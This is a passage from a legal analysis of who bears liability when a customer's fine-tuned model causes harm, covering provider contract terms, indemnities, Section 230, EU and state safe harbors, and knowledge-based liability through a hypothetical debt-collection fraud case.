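Every customer of a fine-tuning service accepts the provider's terms, often by clicking a box. Those terms settle part of the question of liability between the two parties before any harm occurs, and they put nearly all of the risk on the customer.

Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), which govern the Tinker service, the company has "no responsibility or liability to you" for the creation of a fine-tuned model. Because "you" refers to the customer, this clause doesn't change whatever the company may owe to other people. The customer must make sure that its training data suit the purpose and don't break any law, and it promises not to develop a model that violates anyone's rights.

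OpenAI's standard business agreement (May 2025) follows the same pattern. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also follows it through its customer agreement (2026) combined with its separate terms for Bedrock, the service customers use to tune models.

| | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the training data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Customer covers the provider's losses from | Any use of the service, including fine-tuning | Breaches of the terms, the customer's applications and its content | Any use of the service |
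| Provider covers the customer's losses from | Nothing | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Usual cap on damages | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service at fault |
| Monitoring | May review use and content | May use content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse | May scan automatically for abuse |
| Suspension | At any time, without notice | For a breach, a legal requirement or a security emergency | At once, on notice, if the use could be fraudulent or create liability |
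| Customer's data after the account closes | Usually 30 days to download, then the company may delete | OpenAI deletes within 30 days but may keep abusive content | Usually 30 days to retrieve |

OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 agreement with one dated January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-generated summary, describes the same cap and deletion period in the new agreement. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, also machine-generated, describes similar terms at Google. The customer defends Google against claims over the customer's data and applications, and Google can suspend a customer that leaves a policy violation unfixed for 24 hours.

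The EU directive leaves open whether the provider or the customer performs the modification. The Thinking Machines and AWS contracts also imply that the customer does, because they refer to models that "you" fine-tune, although the fine-tuning runs on the providers' computers. A provider could cite this wording in court, but the provider chose it and the victims never agreed to it.

### Who covers whose losses

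An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, typically when an outsider sues. Customers give Thinking Machines and AWS a very broad indemnity. The list of claims OpenAI's customers must cover looks narrower, but it includes claims about the customer's content, which OpenAI's older *Business Terms* define as both the model's inputs and its outputs. That would include most lawsuits over a fine-tuned model's messages.

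The liability caps make the bargain more lopsided. Suppose the business with the unread call-center logs pays Thinking Machines $30,000 a year. The business's model bullies people into paying, and they sue Thinking Machines, which settles for $400,000. As the terms are worded, the business owes the whole $400,000 plus legal fees, because the cap doesn't apply to the customer's indemnity. If Thinking Machines instead botches a training job and costs the business $400,000 in profits, the terms exclude those lost profits and cap other losses at $30,000. The business can get past both limits only in special cases, such as gross negligence, fraud or a violation of law by Thinking Machines.

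In return, some providers indemnify customers against copyright suits. Google Cloud offers two such indemnities, one for the data Google trained its models on and one for what the models generate, while Thinking Machines offers none.

Providers differ on whether this protection still applies after fine-tuning. OpenAI's older terms excluded claims arising from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI. OpenAI's current *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, contain no such blanket exclusion for output. A customer loses the protection if it had no right to use its fine-tuning files, or for other reasons such as ignoring the safety features. AWS withdraws its protection if the infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning. This test is close to the comparison Hacker and Holweg propose for dividing liability, and it requires the same evidence about how the unmodified model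 behaves. AWS's list of protected services names Amazon's own models but not Anthropic's Claude, which customers can tune on Bedrock. Google Cloud's list covers "generally available versions" of Gemini, but it is unclear whether that includes a customer's tuned version.

All of these indemnities concern intellectual property, so the provider may pay if a publisher sues a customer over copied text. None of them applies when a fine-tuned model's output threatens or defrauds a stranger.

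### The right to monitor "(but not the obligation)"

Thinking Machines reserves the right "(but not the obligation) to monitor" customers' use of the service and their inputs, either manually or with software. Lawyers include the parenthetical to preempt two arguments.

One is a claim for breach of contract. Without those words, a customer could argue that the provider had promised to check the customer's data and failed. The honest business whose harmless examples weakened a model's refusals might well make that argument.

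The other comes from negligence law. In the United States, someone who volunteers to protect other people can become liable for doing it carelessly, even if there was no duty to start. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, this can extend to outsiders, for instance when they are hurt because someone relied on the protection. By denying any obligation, the company tries to show that it never took on the job. I would expect this to work better against customers than

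 against strangers, because courts look at what a company actually did, and a provider that scans every file has begun checking whatever its terms call it. Section 324A covers only physical harm, however, so it wouldn't help people who lost money.

The phrase is boilerplate. It also appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026), which don't allow fine-tuning at all, and AWS uses nearly the same words for its public website. Its use is therefore not good evidence that a provider considered checking fine-tuning jobs and decided it was unnecessary. The law could still impose the duty that the contract disclaims.

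The clause can also hurt the provider, because a company that reserves the right to read everything can hardly claim later that it had no way to look. AWS reserves less access. On Bedrock, it may run automated abuse detection, but it promises not to access a customer's tuned model except to maintain or provide the service or to comply with the law. It also promises that the maker of the original model can't access the tuned version. So when a customer tunes Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic can't inspect the result, even though it did the original model's safety training.

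### Cutting off a customer

The power to suspend probably helps outsiders more than any other part of these contracts. Thinking Machines and AWS can both suspend a customer immediately, without first proving fraud, if the customer's use could be fraudulent or could expose anyone to liability. Thinking Machines also disclaims liability for the customer's losses during a suspension, so it has less reason to hesitate when the evidence is incomplete.

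Thinking Machines Lab would have plenty of grounds for removing the debt-collection firm. The acceptable use policy in its terms bans fraud, impersonation, and uploading legally protected information, including financial information, which could cover transcripts full of account numbers. An honest debt collector might break that last rule too. The rule therefore gives the provider an excuse to remove almost anyone in the business, but it doesn't help staff tell which customers are dangerous.

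Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) extends its bans on threats and scams to modified versions of the models the company makes available, including downloaded ones. But the company's only recourse against a customer that has downloaded its model is a contract claim.

The best evidence of what the provider could have seen may be lost when it deletes customer data under an ordinary privacy promise. If the debt-collection firm closed its OpenAI account, OpenAI would normally delete the training file within 30 days, perhaps before any victim had found a lawyer. The agreement lets OpenAI keep abusive content and share information about it to protect others after suspending or terminating a customer, but that helps only if OpenAI has recognized the abuse.

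### What a contract can't shift

Victims haven't agreed to these contracts, so the liability caps don't limit their claims and the arbitration clauses don't keep them out of court. Both Thinking Machines Lab and AWS also deny outsiders rights under their contracts, with a narrow exception at AWS for those its indemnities protect. A victim therefore can't sue the provider for failing to enforce its ban on fraud, though the ban may help show that the provider foresaw fraud.

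Courts also won't enforce some clauses between the parties themselves. California law governs Thinking Machines' terms, and Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or willful injury. California courts have also traditionally wanted clear language before making one company pay for another's active negligence. Thinking Machines' indemnity doesn't mention its own negligence, so the call-center business might avoid paying some of that $400,000 if Thinking Machines' careless checks contributed to the harm. In the EU, Article 15 of the revised Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

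AWS has adjusted its terms to fit limits of this kind. Its *Recent Changes* lists special wording for EU customers, dated September 9, 2025. Under the current agreement, those customers don't have to cover losses to the extent that AWS caused them through gross negligence or willful misconduct, but they still have to cover losses caused by AWS's ordinary negligence.

Large customers can negotiate their terms, while a small firm that clicks "accept" gets the standard ones. In the version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved on April 30, 2026, the customer no longer has to indemnify OpenAI, and the liability cap no longer applies to injury or death resulting from OpenAI's negligence. Federal agencies generally can't promise open-ended payments that Congress hasn't funded, which probably explains the missing indemnity.

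Even the standard terms are useful when both businesses are solvent. The customer knows where its data came from and how it plans to use the model, so it can often manage those risks at lower cost than the provider. Each side can see its exposure in advance, and a victim's lawsuit need not lead to a second one over who reimburses whom. These benefits depend on the customer having money, because even an unlimited indemnity doesn't protect the provider if the customer can't pay.

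### Insurance

Insurance could make such an indemnity worth more, since an insurer may still pay after the firm it covered has dissolved, but Thinking Machines' terms don't require customers to carry it. A policy probably wouldn't have helped the debt-collection victims, because liability insurers generally exclude harm that the policyholder intended, and section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars coverage for willful acts.

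Insurance is more likely to cover a careless customer or a provider accused of negligence, but some insurers have prepared to withdraw that coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own at the time. An exclusion applies only if the insurer includes it in the policy, so coverage for the same loss can differ between providers. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a provider would usually rely on professional or technology liability insurance for claims over lost money.

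### The debt-collection case under the contract alone

If the provider uses terms like those of Thinking Machines, the firm broke them by committing fraud, and the provider may close the firm's account and keep the fees. The victims recover nothing under the contract, because neither company promised them anything.

If some other rule makes the provider pay the $400,000, and it spends another $100,000 on lawyers, its contract entitles it to recover the full $500,000 from the customer. But the customer no longer exists, so the provider bears the whole loss.

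This result doesn't depend on the two facts the case leaves open, which are how odd the transcripts looked and how early a victim complained. The terms allowed the provider to step in but never required it to.

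## What would a safe harbor protect, and what would it cost?

A provider's contract can't take away a stranger's right to sue, but a legislature can. A safe harbor is a rule that frees an intermediary, a business whose service other people use to act, from liability for what those people do. Some safe harbors apply almost regardless of how the intermediary behaves, while others apply only while it meets conditions, such as removing illegal material it learns about.

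### A host punished for moderating

In October 1994 an anonymous user posted on a message board run by Prodigy, an early online service, that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy. Three years earlier a federal court had cleared a rival service, CompuServe, in a similar case because CompuServe didn't review what it carried and so resembled a newsstand. Prodigy, however, had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, as liable for its users' posts as a newspaper is for the letters it prints. After the ruling, the safest way for other services to avoid liability was to stop reviewing their users' posts.

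Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under its main clause, "[n]o provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be treated as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information ..." The protection doesn't depend on how responsibly the provider acts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune from liability for hoax messages that gave out a man's phone number, even though he had complained to AOL repeatedly. The main exceptions are federal crimes, intellectual property and sex trafficking.

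A second clause, Section 230(c)(2), protects services that remove, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable." It mostly matters when someone sues over the removal of their material. A fine-tuning provider that rejects a training file or shuts down a tuned model could plausibly rely on it if the customer sues, although the provider's contract usually already allows it to do both.

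### Who wrote the tuned model's messages?

The main clause covers only information that someone else provided. The statute defines a company as a content provider if it is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The debt-collection firm supplied 3,000 transcripts, but the original model and the training code came from the model provider, whose computers produced every message the victims received.

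In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), an analysis of American law, computer scientists Henderson and Hashimoto and law professor Lemley place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end is a search engine that copies text from other websites. Courts have protected such copying, as in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), which concerned the snippets that Google automatically shows under search results. At the other end is a model that composes new sentences, which they think Section 230 is unlikely to cover. Most language models are much closer to that end.

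They also note that when a user includes examples in a prompt, the model may reuse so much of the user's text that it acts more like a platform passing on what the user wrote. This bears directly on fine-tuning because a training file is a far longer set of examples. If the debt-collection model sends someone a threat that appears word for word in the transcripts, the provider has a decent claim that the firm wrote it. If the model composes a new threat to answer a victim's objections, that claim is much weaker, because no one at the firm wrote the threat and perhaps no one there ever saw it.

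A footnote in the same article is more favorable to providers. Henderson and colleagues think that a company hosting only other people's models likely has immunity for them, though the models' creators may not. This could help Amazon when it hosts Anthropic's Claude, or Microsoft when it hosts a Mistral model. But their example is a chat service that runs finished models, whereas a fine-tuning service also calculates new parameters. To use this argument, the provider must claim that the customer created the tuned model and that it only ran the computers and stored the result.

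That is a reasonable position. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten about advertising tools, argue that a generative tool works the same way whether or not its user has an unlawful purpose, so a platform offering one should keep its immunity. Fine-tuning software is neutral in the same sense. Courts also often ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, a test that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied in *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016). The messages here were unlawful because the firm posed as a court official and invented debts, while the provider contributed the fluent English.

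The provider's best argument for Section 230 protection is that the unlawful content came from the customer. But if an honest business's harmless training file weakens its model's refusals, and the model then helps a stranger write a scam, nothing in the file explains the unlawful content, so the provider can't easily attribute it to the business. Section 230 would therefore protect the provider most securely when the customer intended harm, and those customers are the least likely to be around to pay damages.

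American judges have started to address the neutral-tool argument. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes suits by two groups of investors against Meta over Facebook ads that promoted Chinese penny stocks as part of a pump-and-dump, a scheme to inflate a share price and sell before it collapses. In *Bouck*, the court refused Meta immunity because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the ad copy. The court granted immunity in *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads. A tuned model that writes the entire message looks more like *Bouck*. But losing immunity only lets a case proceed, and the *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost because the court later held that federal securities law overrode their claims.

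Courts in other cases have also been increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI when a defendant seeks early dismissal, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), the law firm's summary of its lawyers' article. One commentator told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" doesn't extend to AI-generated content, but conceded that no court had settled the matter. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it.

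Victims may also be able to avoid the question by suing over a defect in the product. Section 230 concerns liability for content, and Henderson and colleagues note that some courts have let product defect claims go ahead. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), for example, Georgia's highest court allowed a claim that the design of a Snapchat filter, which displayed the user's speed, encouraged fast driving. The debt-collection victims could similarly sue over the provider's defective checks rather than the content of the messages, though a court may decide that this is the same claim in different words.

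### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A regional court in Munich went further than any of these American decisions on May 28, 2026, when it held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under shifting names. The court issued an interim injunction, a provisional order to stop. The injunction covers claims about two publishers and carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

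PPC Land also reports that the court denied Google the protection that hosts enjoy for three reasons: the summaries were in Google's own words rather than the websites', they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would leave people harmed by AI-generated falsehoods without a remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the answers.

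The first two reasons apply easily to a tuned model, which also writes its own sentences and can make claims that appear nowhere in its training file. The third applies less well. When Google's summary invents an accusation, no website owner wrote it, so Google is the only party left to sue. The debt-collection victims can also blame the firm, although it has no money. A provider could add that Google chose to publish the summaries under its own name, while the firm chose the name on the debt-collection messages.

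The judgment isn't final, and Security Management (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. The injunction orders Google to stop making the statements but doesn't decide damages. A fine-tuning provider in Germany should still take the ruling seriously, because the court didn't accept that output is other people's speech just because it comes from automated processing of their material.

### Protection with conditions

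The EU's general rule for hosts is Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. A service that stores information at a user's request isn't liable for it if the service doesn't actually know of illegal content and, where someone claims damages, isn't aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. Article 7 preserves the protection for services that voluntarily investigate in good faith, so a service like Prodigy wouldn't lose protection in the EU merely by moderating content.

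Article 6 fits the training file well, because the customer provided it and the provider stores it. The messages used to defraud people are much harder to describe as information the customer asked the provider to store, because the provider's computers generated them, using parameters those computers had calculated. The EU's highest court has also limited the protection to services that play a neutral role. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), it held that eBay could lose the protection by helping sellers improve the presentation of their offers. A provider whose engineers help a customer choose training examples would run a similar risk, and the same help could also expose it to liability under the American rule on component parts.

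American copyright law has a comparable rule in Section 512 of Title 17. A host avoids paying damages for a user's infringing upload if it doesn't know about the infringement, removes material when it receives a proper notice, and has a policy for cutting off repeat offenders. It loses this protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Section 512 doesn't apply to fraud, but legislators might copy it for AI. The last condition could then exclude fine-tuning providers, which charge for the job and can switch off the model. Courts have required more control than the ability to remove material, since otherwise hardly any commercial host would qualify for protection, but a provider that trains the model has more control than that.

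Henderson and colleagues propose a third kind of condition. Their safe harbor would protect a company from liability for false AI speech if it had designed its system using standard practices for reducing that risk. Those practices could include acting on notices about persistent errors. They admit that a notice system suits ordinary chatbots poorly, since a chatbot writes each answer afresh and there is nothing to take down. It suits hosted fine-tuning much better, because the provider can disable the tuned model. False complaints would still be a problem, as they have been in copyright, and a business might use them to get a competitor's model shut off.

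The value of such a harbor depends on who writes the standards and how often they update them. If the official list of good practices had copied the categories in Microsoft's scan, which left out fraud, a provider could have run the debt-collection job, met every standard and owed nothing.

### Shields written for AI developers

Texas already has an AI-specific shield, but it protects less than it appears to. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), the act prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. According to law firm Jackson Walker's summary, *Texas 89th Legislature*, a defendant isn't liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. Defendants also have a defense if they discover a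 violation through testing or feedback, or if they substantially follow a recognized risk framework such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency.

The shield covers use "in a manner prohibited by this chapter," and only the state's attorney general can enforce the chapter. On its face, it therefore protects a provider only from the state's penalties under this law and does not block an ordinary negligence claim by a stranger, such as one of the debt-collection victims. The sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had first proposed a broader bill requiring developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care. Business groups objected to the burden, and the version that passed dropped that duty.

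On March 20, 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends that Congress bar states from penalizing AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." The wider plan's stated aim is to have one light national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones," so that state rules don't hold back American companies. States could still enforce their general laws, including those that prevent fraud and protect consumers.

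It isn't obvious how those two recommendations fit together. A fine is a penalty, but an order to compensate victims may not be. Alston & Bird, a law firm, finds it unclear how far the recommendation would displace state law. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* contrasts it with Section 230, which prevents courts from treating a service as the speaker of someone else's content. The White House's version would instead limit what states can impose on developers for someone else's unlawful conduct, so a provider wouldn't need to show that the customer wrote the messages. But a provider's failure to check a training file is arguably its own conduct. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) discusses this grey area between what a developer designed and what a third party did with it. The recommendation also doesn't define "developers," so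 a cloud company that tunes someone else's model might fall outside it.

None of this binds a court unless Congress enacts it, and the president's party hasn't agreed on the approach. Two days before the White House acted, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft AI bill that differs from the White House's approach on developer liability and Section 230, the National Law Review reported.

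Two of the leading AI companies took opposite sides on an Illinois bill to limit liability for catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, would exempt a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a report on its tests, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in computing costs.

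OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a change from mostly resisting restrictive bills to promoting a permissive one. OpenAI argued that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, according to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that lacking a guilty state of mind doesn't usually excuse companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, thought a published safety plan was a very weak requirement in exchange for near-total protection.

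The conditions fit fine-tuning particularly poorly. A developer has to follow its protocol before it releases the model, and so before any customer has uploaded a file. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor deployed models, but the protection doesn't depend on whether the developer actually monitors them. A provider could qualify at release, then neglect its checks on customers' jobs, and still be protected as long as the neglect fell short of recklessness.

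The bill stalled in the Senate, which sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, when the last of several deadlines arrived (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which requires outside safety audits of large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, so it gives injured people no new right to sue (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

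Even if SB 3444 had passed, it wouldn't have affected the debt-collection case, because the $400,000 loss was far below the bill's $1 billion property-damage threshold. Its effect would still have been odd, since the victim of a $400,000 fraud could have sued a careless developer, but the survivors of a chemical attack enabled by the same carelessness could not.

### The debt-collection case with a shield and without

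If Section 230 covers the messages, the provider owes nothing, no matter how strange the transcripts looked or how many victims complained, because *Zeran* makes notice irrelevant. The victims have a claim only against the firm, which no longer exists, so they lose all $400,000. A court that followed the reasoning in *Bouck* would probably deny the provider immunity. The victims would then have to prove negligence or fraud, and would face the same difficulty as before in recovering purely financial losses.

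If a conditional rule like Article 6 covered tuned models, the provider's protection would depend on when it learned of the harm and how quickly it acted. Suppose a victim sent the provider a clear complaint, with screenshots, after people had lost $150,000, and the provider let the model run until they had lost another $250,000. The provider would keep its protection for the first $150,000 but could lose it for the rest. The victims would still need some other law that made the provider pay, because Article 6 only removes liability and doesn't create it. If the provider had switched off the model promptly, the victims would have no claim against it, but there would also have been fewer victims. It is harder to say whether odd transcripts in an unread file could count as awareness, because that depends on what the law means by knowledge.

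### What the protection buys

The usual argument for a safe harbor is that investors won't fund a service that could owe unlimited damages for its customers' behavior. The best-known evidence comes from a court decision about Cablevision, an American cable company that let subscribers record programs on its computers instead of on a box at home. Film and television companies sued for copyright infringement, and in August 2008 a federal appeals court held that the subscriber who pressed the button made the copy, not Cablevision. Investors in cloud computing took this as good news for any business that stores and processes files on customers' instructions.

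The economist Josh Lerner measured their response in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), a study supported by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Because the ruling changed the law only in the United States, he compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud companies before and after it. He estimated that the ruling led to $728 million to $1.3 billion in additional investment in American cloud companies over two and a half years.

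The comparison with Europe is sensible because it removes trends that affected both places. It can't remove trends that affected them differently, and the worst of the financial crisis began the month after the ruling. More importantly, Lerner measured investment in cloud companies, not the losses of anyone their customers might have harmed. The study supports the claim that legal risk affects investment. It doesn't show whether the extra investment was worth more than the claims people gave up, and in Cablevision's case those people were large media companies that could look after themselves.

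The ruling is also closer to fine-tuning than it might seem, because it relied on the idea that an automated system merely carries out its user's choice. A provider would say the same about a customer's training job. But a recorder returns the program the subscriber selected, whereas the debt-collection model wrote messages that nobody had selected. The court also considered only whether Cablevision itself had copied the programs, because the plaintiffs had dropped any claim that it was responsible for its subscribers' copying. The decision therefore clarified who had acted but left open when a service should be liable for someone else's act.

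Small providers have a more practical reason to want a shield, because defending a lawsuit is expensive even if they win. A provider that earns $30,000 a year from a customer and spends $100,000 defending a lawsuit over that customer has lost more than three years of that revenue, even if the court clears it. A shield is valuable mainly because it can end the case early, but it has recently become less reliable for that purpose. In August 2026, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a lower court's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection. A company in that position generally has to keep litigating before it can ask a higher court whether it was immune. Some shields also don't help small companies. SB 3444 would have covered only developers that had trained very large models, not start-ups that tune other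 companies' models.

### What it costs

An absolute safe harbor would take away victims' only claim against a company that can pay. It would also remove the provider's legal reason to add a fraud category to its scan or answer a complaint, since neither would change what it owes. Commercial pressure to prevent abuse is weaker here than in social media. Defenders of Section 230 can point out that social media companies moderate heavily despite their immunity, because users and advertisers leave when a site fills with abuse. But the people who received the fake court demands weren't the provider's customers and may never have learned which company ran the model, so they had no business to take elsewhere.

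The argument from moderation is better, and it applies to fine-tuning in a new way. Suppose the provider had mixed 300 of its own examples of polite refusals into the firm's 3,000 transcripts to preserve the model's safety training. The model would probably have been safer, but a plaintiff could cite the provider's examples as proof that the messages were partly its own. Henderson and colleagues identify this problem in their discussion of human feedback. A company that intervenes in what its model produces may lose the immunity it might have kept by ignoring the output, which is roughly the position Prodigy was in in 1995.

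Their answer requires only limited immunity. They read Section 230(c)(2) broadly, so that a company that wouldn't otherwise be liable for its system's design doesn't become liable for trying in good faith to improve the output. The statute's wording may not support that reading, but a legislature could write such a rule for fine-tuning in a sentence or two. The provider's 300 refusals would then not count against it in court, but it would still have to explain why it trained a model on transcripts of a fake court official.

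## When should knowing about a customer's harmful model make the provider liable?

A conditional safe harbor protects a host only until it learns of a wrong. Knowledge-based liability starts at the same moment, but it also gives victims a claim against the provider for failing to act on what it knew. The rule seems fair for hosted fine-tuning because a provider with thousands of honest customers isn't liable for a customer it had no reason to suspect, but it can't keep collecting fees from that customer once it learns of the harm. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as knowledge.

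### Degrees of knowledge

A provider can know about a harmful model in weaker and stronger ways. In the debt-collection case they would look like this:

| Degree of knowledge | What the provider has |
|---|---|
| General awareness | It knows that some customers commit fraud, but not which ones |
| Obvious warning signs | It holds a file in which the model claims to be a court official |
| Willful blindness | Its staff suspect the firm and decide not to open the file |
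| Notice | A victim has sent screenshots of the messages |
| Actual knowledge | An employee has read the transcripts and understood them |

General awareness that some customers misuse a service is almost never enough, because every bank, phone company and web host has it. Actual knowledge of a customer's harmful model is the strongest basis for liability, but victims can rarely prove it without the provider's internal records.

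Courts disagree more about warning signs. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York held that a service can lose the copyright safe harbor for ignoring warning signs only if it was aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. A provider that never opened the firm's file would reply that it wasn't aware of any such facts.

Willful blindness defeats that reply only in extreme cases. *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) concerned a company that copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so simply not checking doesn't qualify.

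A notice may also fail to give a provider knowledge, since some complaints are false and others are too vague to act on. Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets a sensible test: a notice gives a host actual knowledge if a diligent host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A screenshot of a fake court demand would often meet that test.

### What American courts require beyond knowledge

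In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance." The companies knew that ISIS supporters used their services, and the family argued that they had done too little to remove these users. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and nothing connected their services closely to this attack.

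The Court left open the possibility that a supplier of routine services might be liable if it provided them in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous. The justices cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order drug company had sold a doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could use. A fine-tuning provider running an ordinary job for an unknown customer resembles Twitter, but it starts to resemble the drug company if its staff can see that the order only makes sense if the customer is committing fraud.

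The music companies that sued Cox, an internet service provider, had much more specific evidence. Their contractor sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. But Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

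In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the majority seems to have rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

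Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but only because the plaintiffs couldn't prove Cox meant to help infringers. They would have let courts infer intent when a defendant knows harm is substantially certain to follow and goes ahead anyway. Sotomayor gave the example of a customer who tells an internet company that he needs a new connection because the last company cut him off for piracy. She wrote that, under the majority's rule, the new company can sign him up without fear of liability.

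A fine-tuning provider would cite *Cox*, since its service also has many lawful uses. The victims could answer that the relevant product is the tuned model, not the service. Cox sold every subscriber the same connection and couldn't directly control how they used it, whereas the provider built this model to match the firm's examples and could switch it off. If the model does little except impersonate officials, it looks tailored to fraud. The provider would then argue that its software tailored the model without anyone forming an intention, and the majority opinion doesn't clearly resolve that argument.

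The victims can also sue the provider as an accomplice to fraud, which *Cox* doesn't prevent because it concerns copyright. State courts decide for themselves who counts as an accomplice, and many follow section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It covers a defendant who knows that someone else is committing a wrong and gives that person substantial help. Accomplices to fraud can be liable for purely financial losses, which victims can't recover through most product and negligence claims here.

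The provider has to know about the specific wrongdoing. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court considered banks whose customers had run a Ponzi scheme and allegedly carried cash out in unmarked duffel bags. The court held that these suspicious signs didn't amount to actual knowledge of the fraud, but it accepted that ordinary banking services can be substantial help if the bank actually knows. By that reasoning, hosting the debt-collection model after reading a convincing complaint could make the provider an accomplice, unless Section 230 blocks the claim.

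### Google's own words in Germany

The Autocomplete judgment shows that a company's knowledge can matter even when the content is its own. When people typed the name of a German business's founder, Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud." In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice treated the suggestions as Google's own content because its software had produced them. But the court didn't require Google to check them all in advance. Google's duty to investigate generally began when the person affected told it about a violation.

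A court that adopted this approach wouldn't have to decide whether the firm or the provider wrote the debt-collection messages. It could accept that the provider's computers generated them and still ask when the provider learned of them.

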